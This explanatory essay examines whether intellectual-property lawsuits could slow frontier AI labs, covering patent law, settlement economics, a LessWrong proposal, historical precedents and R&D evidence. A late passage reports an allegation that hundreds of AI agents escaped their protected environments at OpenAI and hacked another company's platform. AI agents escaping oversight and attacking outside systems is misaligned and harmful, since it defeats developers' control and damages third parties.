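# Can intellectual property lawsuits slow frontier AI development, or would they backfire?

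## Patents, trade secrets and what a lawsuit can force a company to do

Intellectual property law lets people and companies sue when someone uses their inventions, creative works or confidential business information without permission. A company that loses a patent suit may have to pay damages and, less often, stop using a method. Some people worried about advanced artificial intelligence have asked whether a campaign of patent suits could slow the frontier labs, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. Others object that labs facing such suits would start to patent methods they now keep secret. Patents are public, so the campaign might reveal those methods to everyone. Both ideas depend on what rights a patent grants, how a defendant can respond to a suit, and why so many suits end in a payment rather than a verdict. US law matters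 most because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California.

### What a patent grants and what it costs

The United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines applications and issues patents. A patent gives its owner "the right to exclude others" from making, using, selling or importing the invention, according to the USPTO's *Patents*. It does not entitle the owner to use the invention, since someone else may hold an older patent that covers part of it, and it does not oblige the owner to make anything. The USPTO also explains that an owner can sell a patent, mortgage it or leave it to heirs, so the person who sues need not be the inventor.

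A patent expires about 20 years after its filing date, or sooner if the owner stops paying maintenance fees. The owner's right begins only when the patent office grants the patent, commonly two years or more after filing. Anyone who wanted to sue an AI lab next month would therefore need a patent that somebody applied for years ago, on technology as it stood then. A US patent applies only in the United States and its territories, so an owner who wants to block the same method in Japan also needs a Japanese patent.

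In exchange, the inventor has to teach the invention to the public. Section 112 of the Patent Act, in the text on govinfo, the federal publications site, demands a description in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", good enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use the invention. The test goes back to a Supreme Court case of 1916, and the USPTO still applies it: would the skilled reader need an undue or unreasonable amount of experimentation? The office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, whether or not it has decided to grant the patent. An unlucky applicant can thus publish a method and get nothing for it. (Applicants who file only in the United States can opt out and keep the application secret until the grant.)

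Section 112 also requires a patent to describe the "best mode", the best way the inventor knows of carrying out the invention. But since a 2011 reform, courts no longer strike down a patent for leaving it out, so a company has some room to describe a version that works while holding back the one it prefers. The patent's legal force comes from its claims, the numbered sentences at the end that define exactly what others may not do.

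### Trade secrets and copyright

A company that dislikes this bargain can keep its information secret instead. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. Protection requires no application and has no expiry date, so a lab's method for preparing training data could stay protected for decades if nobody leaks it.

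Trade secret law protects against little besides theft, bribery and broken promises of confidentiality. The typical defendant is a former employee or the rival that hired them. A competitor that finds the same method independently, or works it out by studying the product, does not violate trade secret law. Independent invention is no defense to patent infringement, however, so a lab that keeps a method secret runs the risk that someone else will patent it. US law gives the earlier user a defense if it can prove commercial use at least a year before the other side filed for the patent, but that requires bringing evidence about the secret to court.

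Copyright covers expression, such as text, images, music and program code as written, but not ideas or methods. So a copyright owner cannot stop a lab from using a particular training algorithm. Copyright arises automatically when the author sets the work down, and the author does not have to disclose anything in return. The copyright disputes over AI training are about whether companies' copying of books, articles and pictures as training data qualifies as fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

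### Patent owners that make no products

A patent is a right to stop others, and its owner can sell it, so a business can consist of little except patents. A non-practicing entity (NPE), which critics call a "patent troll", owns patents but makes no product using them, and earns money by licensing them or suing. A practicing entity owns patents and also sells products. *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) starts from the definition of an NPE used by RPX, a company that tracks patent litigation. Under that definition, an NPE gets most of its revenue from licensing or enforcement and, as far as RPX can verify, sells nothing that would expose it to a patent suit in return. This includes lone inventors and universities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition agency, prefers the narrower term "patent assertion entity", meaning a firm that buys patents from others to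 assert them.

The risk of being countersued discourages manufacturers from suing each other over patents. They often collect patents so they can countersue, a practice known as defensive patenting, and two companies that each hold many patents may sign a cross-license that lets each use the other's. A case study of wireless chips in the FTC's *Patent Assertion Entity Activity* (2016) shows how far this keeps manufacturers out of court. Only 1% of their wireless patent licenses came out of litigation, compared with nearly 90% for assertion entities whose business was to sue first and whose targets had nothing to countersue over.

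Discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, gives NPEs a further advantage. Each side has to hand over relevant documents and let its people answer questions under oath. A company accused of infringement has engineers, design files, source code and sales records, and the plaintiff can ask for all of it. An NPE may have only a few employees, none of whom built the invention, so it has less to hand over. Cohen and colleagues make this point, and the FTC reached the same view.

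The size of the advantage in dollars is less certain. For its 2025 *Report of the Economic Survey*, the American Intellectual Property Law Association asked practitioners to compare the costs of bringing and defending a patent suit. Half answered "about the same" and only a quarter thought suing was cheaper. But the question covered all kinds of patent suits, including those between manufacturers with equally large archives.

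### From complaint to settlement

A suit opens with a complaint in a federal district court. The judge typically issues a protective order early on, according to *Early case management*, part of a World Intellectual Property Organization guide for judges. The order limits who may see confidential material, and the parties often argue over details such as whether in-house lawyers may see it. If a lab hands over a training method in discovery, the opponent's lawyers and experts see it, but the public learns of it only if it surfaces in open filings or at trial.

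In the Northern District of California, whose patent rules many other courts have adopted, the plaintiff has 14 days after the first case conference to spell out which claims the defendant infringes and how. The defendant then has 45 days to explain why the patent is invalid. About seven months after the conference, the judge holds a claim construction hearing to decide what the disputed words in the claims mean. This hearing can decide the case, because a claim may cover the defendant's product only if a word is read broadly. The FTC cites a median time to trial of 29 months for 2010 to 2014.

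A defendant has several ways to get out of a patent suit, and the cheapest is to challenge the patent's eligibility. Section 101 of the Patent Act does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and since the Supreme Court tightened the rule, most famously in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), some judges have dismissed cases early on this ground. Early dismissal is less likely when the judge finds a factual dispute about what was already conventional in the field or needs to interpret the patent's claims before ruling.

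The classic defense is prior art, meaning anything public before the filing date. It can defeat the patent if it already shows the invention or makes it obvious. This is hard to prove in court, because judges presume that a granted patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence that it is not.

Inter partes review moves the prior-art fight to the patent office, where a panel of three administrative judges applies no such presumption. The challenger has to show only that invalidity is more likely than not. There are strings attached:

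- The challenger can rely only on patents and printed publications, so eligibility arguments stay in court.
- A company that faces a suit must file within a year of receiving the complaint.
- A challenger who loses at the end cannot go back to court with any ground it raised, or reasonably could have raised.

The process takes about 18 months. Menell and Schmitt, in *United States of America*, their chapter of the WIPO guide, count 8,578 patents challenged by petition up to October 2022. The board struck down at least one claim in 2,749 of them, about a third, and every claim in 890. Access to the procedure has varied widely since then. Squires and Duffy (2026), in *Returning Merits-Based Considerations to PTAB*, report that the office turned away about 60% of petitions on discretionary grounds in June 2025 and 15% in September 2026.

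The defendant can also show that it does not do what the patent claim describes. A claim generally covers a product or process only if every element of the claim is present, so a company that drops or changes one step may avoid infringing. Anyone can buy a phone and take it apart, but an outsider cannot see how an AI lab trained its model, so a plaintiff may have trouble establishing infringement before the case reaches discovery.

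### The price of settling

Of the lawsuits in the FTC's study that settled, two thirds did so within a year of filing. Both sides find settling early attractive.

Let *p* be the defendant's chance of losing, *D* the damages if it loses, *C* the defendant's legal costs and *c* the plaintiff's. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers. Going to trial therefore costs the defendant *pD* + *C* on average, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount to settle. The plaintiff can expect *pD* − *c* from a trial and should accept any settlement above that. The gap between the two figures is *C* + *c*, the total legal costs the two sides save by settling.

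Suppose the defendant has a 20% chance of losing $50 million, its defense costs $4 million and the plaintiff's case costs $2 million. Expected damages are $10 million. The defendant will pay up to $14 million to settle, and the plaintiff will take anything over $8 million. If they settle at the midpoint, $11 million, the defendant pays $1 million more than its expected damages, only because its lawyers cost more than the plaintiff's.

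The $4 million is realistic because it is AIPLA's median cost of defending an NPE suit through trial and appeal when $25 million or more is at stake. Of that, $1.3 million is spent by the end of discovery. Few lawyers answered this part of the survey, and the sample for the matching averages was 22. The $2 million is an assumed cost for a plaintiff with lighter discovery. If the plaintiff also had to spend $4 million, it would settle for as little as $6 million.

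The range moves a lot with the facts. These variations keep legal costs at $4 million and $2 million:

| Situation | Chance of losing | Damages | Least the plaintiff accepts | Most the defendant pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 20% | $50 million | $8 million | $14 million |
| Prior-art challenge halves the risk | 10% | $50 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| Very weak patent | 2% | $50 million | less than zero | $5 million |
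| Very large claim | 20% | $5 billion | $998 million | $1,004 million |

AIPLA puts the median cost of an inter partes review on a computing patent at about $500,000 through appeal, so a challenge that really did halve the risk would be a bargain. The plaintiff with the very weak patent would lose money by going to trial. But a defendant that believes the threat of a trial might still pay millions to avoid the legal bill, and lawyers call this kind of case a nuisance suit.

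The FTC thought it saw this pattern in the licenses granted by patent assertion entities that mainly sued. Of those licenses, 77% brought in less than $300,000, roughly the low end of what it then cost to defend a suit by a non-practicing entity through discovery. The FTC inferred that discovery costs, more than the value of the technology, may set the price of a license. The Heritage Foundation's *The FTC's PAE Study Recommendations* objects that the $300,000 benchmark comes from a single survey and that the FTC ignored legitimate reasons to settle for such sums. The second objection has some force, because a suit over a sound patent on a minor feature, with a 50% chance of winning $400,000, also has an expected value of $200,000. The settlement amount alone therefore doesn't show whether a suit was a bluff.

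The formula leaves out injunctions, which are court orders to stop using or selling something. If a defendant sees even a 1% chance that a court will shut down a $2 billion business, it should be willing to pay $20 million more. Using such a threat to extract more than the patented invention is worth is called hold-up, and it has been less effective since the Supreme Court tightened the standard for injunctions in 2006.

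It also assumes that both sides agree on the odds and that both want money. If the plaintiff in the first example believed its chance was 40%, it would hold out for $18 million, the defendant would stop at $14 million, and they would go to trial. If the plaintiff instead sued to slow a lab down, and valued keeping the case alive at more than $6 million, it would reject any offer the lab ought to make. But it would then give up the payments that NPEs rely on and would need another source of funds.

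### How suits could slow a lab, and how they could backfire

Settlements and damages are probably a poor way to slow the largest labs. A company with a budget of $10 billion a year spends $14 million in about half a day, and it would take about seventy settlements of that size every year to use up a tenth of its budget. Very large verdicts do happen, but Lex Machina (2025), a legal data company, put the damages awarded in all US patent litigation in 2024 at a little over $4.3 billion, less than half of that hypothetical budget.

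Staff time is harder to replace than money. The engineers who built the accused system have to find the documents, explain the code and testify, and a lab may have only a few people who know a given training system well. Judges can limit this burden by capping the hours of testimony and the number of employees whose files the plaintiff may search. An injunction would slow a lab far more, if a plaintiff could get one and the lab could not design its way around the claim. Suits might also make hiring harder by reducing the money for salaries or making managers cautious about new positions. Trade secret suits affect hiring more directly, since they often target people who have just changed jobs.

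The main way lawsuits could backfire is by leading labs to publish their methods. A lab that wants patents to countersue with has to describe its methods in them, where competitors can read the descriptions. These patents don't deter a non-practicing entity (NPE), which has no product to countersue over, so a lab would have more reason to patent against rivals like Google or Microsoft. It might also publish some methods without patenting them, to create prior art that stops anyone else from patenting them.

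Labs could equally decide to disclose less. If plaintiffs search papers and technical blog posts for signs of infringement, the simplest response is to stop publishing them. That would slow the spread of methods between companies and leave outside safety researchers with less to examine.

*Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2014), the working-paper version of their study, presents a model in which non-practicing entities (NPEs) can help small inventors enforce their rights against large infringers. But once NPEs become good at bringing frivolous suits, defense costs in the model push out some firms that would have produced useful inventions without infringing anything. A $4 million defense would take a fifth of a start-up's $20 million annual budget. Suits against the whole field could therefore leave the biggest labs with fewer competitors.

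## The proposal to slow AI with patent lawsuits

The idea developed on LessWrong, an online forum where many members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In June 2022, Pablo Repetto's *Could patent trolling delay AI timelines* raised it as a question. ("Timelines" are forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive.) Repetto doubted that software patents would be enough, or that using them this way was desirable, but thought they might have a place on "a sliding scale of deterrence options". A later LessWrong post, *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, proposed it as a plan. Its author admits to knowing "next to nothing about patent law" and asks for corrections, and readers supplied several.

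### From invention to lawsuit

Under the plan, an inventor who knows the field well would find a profitable method for raising AI capabilities before the labs do, and patent it. The inventor could keep the patent or apply to sell it to a nonprofit, arguing that the invention is both lucrative and harmful. An altruistic inventor might accept less than a company would pay. The patent's owner would then stop others from using the method and sue infringers. If the suits succeeded, AI products would become slower or more expensive to run, the business would become less profitable, and fewer researchers would work on dangerous capabilities.

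US law allows patent owners to refuse licenses, and under the Patent Act, declining to license or use a patent is not misuse. But an activist who wins a suit may still be unable to stop the company from using the method. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 ruling on injunctions, plaintiffs that sell nothing have had difficulty getting one, and a judge who denies an injunction can instead order the loser to pay a royalty on future use. The activist would then, in effect, be licensing the patent against its wishes. Someone who replied to Repetto expected roughly this outcome, arguing that a patent mostly earns license fees and that trying to stop a company from using a method means "years of litigation". If AI improves fast enough, the race to develop it will be over before the case is decided.

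As the later post points out, the plan could also speed a technology up. If rivals would have found the method 5 years after the filing anyway, a 20-year patent can keep it from them for up to 15 more. If they would have needed 25 years, they can use it 5 years early, once the patent expires. In AI, rivals are more likely to find a method soon after the filing, and the patent office is too slow for such short gaps. In another LessWrong post, *patent process problems*, bhauth (2024) gives average waits of 20 months for the office's first response and more than 25 months for a patent. A lab that found the same method a year after the filing could use it for another year before anyone had a patent to sue with.

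The author also worried that a research exemption would let academics keep using the method, but that exemption barely exists in US courts. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, limited it to amusement, idle curiosity and strictly philosophical inquiry, so ordinary university research does not qualify.

A larger gap is that a US patent does not cover training runs in other countries. Importing the finished model probably wouldn't infringe a patent on the training method either, because the same court held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that the ban on importing the products of a patented process covers physical goods, not information.

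### What readers objected to

A commenter pointed out that large technology companies protect themselves from patent suits by building patent portfolios and signing cross-licenses. Labs facing lawsuits might do the same, and would then have to disclose inventions "that they are currently keeping secret". The author replied that this disclosure problem was "sufficient to change my mind" about using activist patents against AI extinction risk, but remained curious about using them in animal welfare, public health or fracking.

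The author may have conceded too quickly. A patent portfolio is useless against a plaintiff with no products, so an activist's suit gives a lab no direct reason to build one. Publishing its methods as prior art against the activist's future filings would help the lab more. Nobody in the thread offered evidence on whether lawsuits lead companies to patent more, though the history of the chip industry is somewhat relevant.

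The same commenter thought that labs would hardly change their behavior until the plaintiff had a large reserve for lawsuits, preferably hundreds of millions of dollars. A lucky plaintiff might build that reserve from verdicts and settlements. It is far more than a single lawsuit needs. If the plaintiff's costs matched the $4 million that AIPLA reports for defending a large NPE case, $200 million would pay for 50 suits through appeal. An activist would find it hard to attract lawyers who work for a share of the winnings or investors who finance suits, because they generally hope for a settlement and the activist intends to turn settlements down. The author accepted that philanthropists would have to pay.

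The commenter thought even a well-funded campaign would gain only "a little time". Technology companies have dealt with patent trolls since around 1980, and the commenter had never seen talented young people stay out of the industry because of them. This is one person's impression, but it is some evidence that lawsuits would not scare off recruits.

Repetto's respondent, who works on AI and has a few software patents, argued that a patent on a form of learning is "essentially useless" if a lab uses the method without revealing it. Plaintiffs can sometimes prove hidden use, as the suits against AI companies show. Still, the difficulty of detecting use pushes an activist toward patenting visible applications, such as translation services or self-driving cars, and a patent on one application does little to slow research on the underlying models. The respondent also doubted that the Machine Intelligence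 Research Institute, the AI-risk nonprofit Repetto had in mind as a possible plaintiff, was any better than others at predicting applications.

Another reader was uncomfortable with the inventing itself because it seemed too much like gain-of-function research, where virologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Someone who works out how to make AI more capable has advanced AI, whatever they mean to do with the patent. The author answered that somebody will probably invent profitable technologies anyway. If so, the activist does less harm by inventing them, but has to do it before companies with far more researchers and computers do.

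A commenter who had once patented something suggested that activists could skip the research, since the patent office does not require a working invention. They could patent ideas "in a scattershot manner", both good and bad, then sue anyone else who made one of them work.

### Could an activist have patented FlashAttention?

The post's example is FlashAttention, a faster way to run transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer's attention step compares every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text with every other, which produces 64 million scores for 8,000 tokens. A straightforward program writes all these scores to the graphics chip's large but slow main memory and then reads them back. In May 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues published a method that avoids this by processing the scores in small blocks inside the chip's fast memory and keeping running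 totals, which gives the same result. They reported training GPT-2, a 2019 language model, up to three times as fast as with a common implementation.

An outsider who read Dao and colleagues' paper could not have patented the method the next day, because the paper was prior art and only the inventors, or someone they have transferred their rights to, can apply. The inventors had a year after publication to apply in the United States. Europe has no general grace period, so publishing the paper ended their chance there. An activist organization would have had to buy the rights from them in time or invent the method first.

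If it had invented the method and filed in early May 2022, its patent would still have had to avoid claiming what earlier work had disclosed. Nvidia researchers had described the running totals in 2018, and Google researchers had shown in December 2021 that attention does not need to store all the scores at once. The patent could have claimed mainly the particular way of moving blocks between the two kinds of memory.

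A patent claim on FlashAttention's original method could have been easy to avoid. The original program's outer loop goes through blocks of data called keys and values, and its inner loop goes through blocks called queries. FlashAttention-2, released in July 2023, swapped the two loops and ran about twice as fast. A claim that specified the original order would not have covered it. A broader claim might have covered both versions, but it would have been closer to the earlier Google work and easier to invalidate.

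The author also wondered whether FlashAttention is an unpatentable abstract idea or a product of engineering. In the LessWrong thread *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly*, Matthew Barnett explains that US courts generally reject patents on algorithms in the abstract but often allow them on specific implementations. FlashAttention has a fair chance of passing that test because it concerns how a real chip moves data. In *Enfish v. Microsoft* (2016), the Federal Circuit held that a new way to organize a database was eligible for a patent because it improved how the computer itself worked.

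Barnett's other, stronger objection is that much of the progress in AI comes from training larger models for longer on more hardware, an idea too abstract to patent.

Getting the patent and suing over it would also have taken years. If it took 25 months from filing to grant, the patent would have been issued around June 2024. At the 29-month median the FTC cites, a suit filed immediately would have reached trial in November 2026, after the labs had used the method for four and a half years.

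### Patenting an idea nobody has built

The commenter with the scattershot plan was right that the inventor does not have to build anything, because filing a complete description legally counts as making the invention. Applicants may include predicted results as long as they do not present them as experiments they have run. But the description must still pass the undue-experimentation test for everything the claim covers, and that test is hardest to pass for broad claims to things the inventor has not worked out.

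Samuel Morse's telegraph patent claimed his apparatus and also any use of electric current to print characters at a distance, "however developed". In *O'Reilly v. Morse* (1853), which another answer in Barnett's thread quotes, the Supreme Court refused to let him own methods that he "indeed had not invented". The Court relied on that case in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023) when it ruled against Amgen, which had identified 26 antibodies that lower cholesterol but claimed every antibody that did the same job in the same way, possibly millions of them. Scientists would have had to find the rest by trial and error.

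A claim to any training method that halves computing costs by reordering the data would fail for the same reason. A claim to one particular reordering rule, with the formulas and enough detail to program it, could succeed even if nobody had tested it, but it would cover much less. An activist could therefore patent a thousand guesses without running the experiments, but most would be methods that no lab wants, because people in machine learning often can't tell which of a hundred plausible tricks will work until they try them. Labs could also read how to use the good ones in the patent applications, which are usually published 18 months after filing.

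The patent office would grant some patents on overbroad guesses. bhauth notes that an examiner spends about nineteen hours on the average patent, and a commenter in the *How unusual is the fact that there is no AI monopoly* thread points out that the office usually hears nothing from the applicant's competitors. Bad patents tend to be invalidated later, when a defendant can afford to challenge them, as frontier labs can.

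### When the plaintiff admits it wants to obstruct

Unlike an ordinary NPE, which can tell the judge that it wants to be paid, an activist would probably have told its donors in writing that it wants to slow the defendant down. If the patent is weak, those statements become evidence of bad faith. They matter less if the patent is sound, because a patent owner is entitled to try to stop others from using the invention.

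Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure forbids filing court papers to harass the other side, cause unnecessary delay or run up its costs. Asking for an injunction against a product does not break this rule merely because the injunction would delay the product, but filing motions to keep engineers busy probably does. Under a separate statute, a judge can make lawyers personally pay the costs they cause by dragging out a case "unreasonably and vexatiously". That risk might make good lawyers reluctant to join an openly obstructive campaign.

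The larger risk is having to pay the defendant's legal bill. Section 285 of the Patent Act lets a judge order the loser to pay the winner's attorney fees in "exceptional" cases. Under *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness* (2014), a case is exceptional if it stands out for the weakness of one side's position or for how unreasonably that side litigated. Judges may consider motive.

Eon-Net, an NPE, and related companies had filed more than 100 suits and offered to settle for far less than a defense would cost. In 2011 the Federal Circuit upheld about $631,000 in fees and sanctions against Eon-Net and its lawyer in a suit against the bank Flagstar. A campaign with $200 million could absorb many such awards.

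Fee awards would also make a lab less willing to settle. In the earlier example of a very weak patent, the defendant should pay up to $5 million to avoid a trial. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of recovering its fees if it wins, that limit drops to about $3 million.

A lab could also sue the activist for abuse of process or malicious prosecution. For abuse of process, the lab would have to show that the activist misused a court procedure for an ulterior purpose, and in California filing and pursuing a lawsuit is not enough. For malicious prosecution, the lab would first have to win the original case, then prove both malice and that the activist had no reasonable grounds to sue. The fundraising letters might prove malice, so the activist's protection is a patent that a reasonable lawyer would have sued on. Scattershot filing is unlikely to produce one.

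### Earlier attempts to restrain a technology with patents

The LessWrong post reports that a quick search found no inventor who had tried its plan. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, came close. In 1997 he and Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, applied for a patent on embryos and animals that mix human and animal cells. Newman had made none and did not intend to. They hoped either to get the patent and block such work until it expired, or to get the patent office to rule that nobody could patent these creatures.

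They got roughly the second result. The office rejected the application over about seven years, partly because the claims could have covered a human being, and Newman did not go to court. Companies now had less reason to invest, since they could not expect a monopoly either, but the lack of a patent also left anyone free to use the method. Scientists reported human–pig embryos in 2017 and human–monkey embryos in 2021.

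In 1934 the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction, before he knew of an element that would sustain one. He feared that others would use the idea to build a bomb, so in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty, which kept it secret until 1949. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin at the end of 1938, and in spring 1939 a French team published evidence that a chain reaction was possible, although Szilard had asked them to hold such results back. Keeping the patent secret avoided revealing the idea, but it could not stop others from finding the same physics within five years. A private activist could not count on this route today, because the US government decides which patent applications stay secret on national security grounds.

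The Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts, has used its patents to restrict how others use its technology. When it licensed the gene-editing tool CRISPR to Monsanto for use in crops in 2016, it ruled out sterile seeds, tobacco products and gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population. Monsanto had a reason to accept these limits because it could use the technology in other ways, which an owner who refuses every license can't offer. The conditions also bind only companies that need Broad's permission, and the University of California and its partners hold rival CRISPR patents.

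Cason Schmit and Jennifer Wagner want to do something similar for AI. In Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023), they propose that developers share models and training data under licenses with ethical conditions that would also apply to anything built from them. A quasi-governmental body would pool the developers' enforcement rights and fine violators, making it a "troll for good". As more developers join, a holdout loses access to more models and data, though a frontier lab that builds its own might not lose much. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter under *How to troll for good* suspected that such trolls would kill only start-ups, while the giants were "invincible".

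### Asking a court for a freeze

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed jointly with Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI in a California court on November 12, 2026, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The four nonprofits want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That is much more than a patent owner could ask for.

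The nonprofits' suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices, and has nothing to do with intellectual property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the nonprofits consider five practices unlawful: building AI that repeatedly improves itself, pursuing general intelligence or superintelligence, and releasing systems that could cause a catastrophe, break into outsiders' computers or escape their developers' control.

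They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. As their opening example, they allege that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later.

A lab can avoid infringing a patent by changing a step in its training method, but that would not get it around a court order against developing new models. The nonprofits don't have to own an invention, publish one or prove that a lab secretly uses it, and the labs would gain nothing by patenting in response. But the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that frontier development breaks the law and that a freeze is the right remedy, which would be very difficult.

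The plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property, a legal requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. They say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this requirement may be less of an obstacle than it looks. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13.

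State governments have brought related suits. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But after Florida's filing, a spokesperson for OpenAI said that training of its strongest models was on hold until the company had added more safeguards.

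That is a real slowdown at a frontier lab, and it happened without a court ruling. It is unclear how much Florida's lawsuit contributed, since the July escape had also given OpenAI reasons to stop. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, asking among other things for an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

The labs can also be sued for agreeing to slow down. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September suit over an alleged agreement among the four companies to slow their AI development. If a judge imposed the nonprofits' freeze, the companies could at least respond to such a suit by saying they were obeying a court order.

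## What happened to research spending at companies sued by non-practicing entities

The best-known evidence on whether patent suits reduce research comes from American companies that non-practicing entities (NPEs) sued for money between 2005 and 2015. Cohen and colleagues combined RPX's records of those suits with the accounts of publicly traded companies and found that companies that settled with an NPE, or lost to one in court, later spent roughly 20% less on research and development than those that did neither. If frontier labs reacted the same way, a lawsuit campaign would look much more promising. But the 20% figure is less reliable than it sounds, and the lawsuits probably did not cause all of the difference.

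### Whom NPEs sue

In the RPX data, suits by NPEs rose from fewer than 600 in 2005 to almost 3,800 in 2015, while suits by practicing entities stayed below 2,000 a year. Part of the jump around 2012 comes from a new law that made plaintiffs file separate suits against companies they used to sue together. In 2015, NPEs sued about 11% of all public companies.

Cohen and colleagues wanted to know whether NPEs sue companies that infringe or companies that can pay. They could not observe infringement, since most cases settle before anyone examines the evidence, so they looked at cash. In an average year, a public company had an 8.6% chance of facing an NPE suit. An extra $4.3 billion in cash, which is one standard deviation, raised that chance to 16%. The average company held $579 million, so a company would need about eight times the average cash to face nearly double the risk.

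The source of a company's money hardly affected its chance of being sued by an NPE. Companies don't report cash by division, so the study used the gross profits of conglomerates' divisions instead. When profits rose by one standard deviation in divisions that could plausibly use the patent, the chance of a suit rose by 0.71 percentage points, from a base of about 3.2%. The same rise in unrelated divisions added 0.58 points. In the study's example, a company earns all its revenue from lumber, but an NPE would probably still sue it over its unprofitable information technology division.

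NPEs' preference for cash-rich targets came almost entirely from patent assertion entities, which brought 88% of the NPE suits. Practicing entities, small inventors suing over their own patents, and plaintiffs in environmental, labor or securities cases did not show this preference. NPEs also preferred companies with fewer patent lawyers, and were about 19% more likely to sue a company that was busy with a lot of other litigation.

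This targeting makes the suits' effects hard to measure. Companies that NPEs sue are richer than other companies and have different prospects, so simply comparing them with companies that nobody sued could mislead.

### Companies that settled and companies that escaped

Cohen and colleagues therefore compared companies that NPEs had sued with other companies that NPEs had sued. One group settled or lost in court. The other group won, or had the case dismissed. For each company they took average yearly R&D spending in the two years after the suit began and subtracted the average for the two years before. The effect they report is the change in the first group minus the change in the second, a method called difference-in-differences:

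Effect = (after − before, settled or lost) − (after − before, dismissed or won)

The effect can be negative even if no company cut its research budget. Suppose companies that settled raised their spending from $400 million a year to $450 million, while companies that escaped raised theirs from $400 million to $614 million. The effect would be −$164 million, the difference between the two increases.

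That is about the size of the effect they found. The table also shows their second test, which measures later R&D as a share of the company's assets and adjusts for differences in market value, cash, recent stock returns and other litigation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the effects consistent with the data. They were calculated from the statistics in the paper.

| Who sued | Settled or lost | Dismissed or won | Difference in yearly R&D | Difference as a share of assets |
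|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPEs | 1,929 | 533 | −$164 million (−$209 million to −$119 million) | −1.73 points (−3.3 to −0.1) |
| Practicing entities | 175 | 38 | +$168 million (−$89 million to +$424 million) | +0.58 points (−5.4 to +6.6) |

The 20% comes from dividing the 1.73 in the last column by 8.7, the percentage of its assets that the average company in the test spent on R&D. The range runs from about 2% of research spending to 38%, so the data are good evidence that there is a difference but rather poor evidence of its size.

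Large companies dominate the dollar figure, although it looks more precise. The average public company in the full dataset spent only $77 million a year on R&D, and more than half reported none, so a typical defendant can't have cut its R&D by $164 million a year.

Suits by practicing entities did not lead to a similar fall in research spending, and Cohen and colleagues treat the contrast as a sign that NPE suits are unusually harmful. They say they don't know why a competitor's suit would be harmless, especially since competitors are more likely to get an injunction. One suggestion they received is that competition between the two companies is part of the reason. A company that has just lost to a rival may have a greater need for new products.

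The apparent difference between the two groups may not be real. With only 38 companies in the comparison group, the test of research spending as a share of assets can't distinguish no effect from a fall three times as large as the one after NPE suits. The test in dollars does seem to rule out a fall of $164 million, but a few very large companies could skew an average over 38 observations.

### Did losing cause the difference?

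Companies do not settle at random. Suppose two phone makers face the same NPE. One has a promising new model and fights. The other is losing customers, settles to save on legal fees, and cuts its research budget the next year because sales are down. The test would count the difference in their research spending as an effect of settling. Cohen and colleagues warn that an unobserved factor, such as a lack of real innovative effort at the company, could explain both the loss and the lower spending.

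R&D spending in the two groups was not clearly diverging before the suits. Between the third and the second year before the suit, it grew by $19 million more at companies that later settled or lost than at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some evidence against a long-running decline at the companies that settled or lost, but one year of earlier growth reveals little about troubles that began around the time of the suit.

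*Patent Rights, Innovation and Firm Exit* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) uses the fact that the Federal Circuit assigns judges to cases at random. Some judges are more willing to strike down patents, so whether an owner loses a patent depends partly on chance. That design supports a much firmer causal claim, but it measures what happens to patent owners. No similar random process determines which defendants settle with an NPE.

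Dismissals can also hide settlements. The parties may agree on a confidential payment and then ask the judge to dismiss the case, which puts a company that paid in the comparison group of companies that didn't. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate too small, and they are right if the hidden settlers behave like the other companies that paid. If a third of the comparison group had secretly settled, a true difference of $246 million would appear as $164 million. But if it is mostly large, growing companies that insist on secrecy, the comparison group would contain too many of them, and their growth would exaggerate the effect. The researchers say they get similar results when they leave out the settlements, though that comparison must rely on far fewer cases, since few NPE suits reach a verdict.

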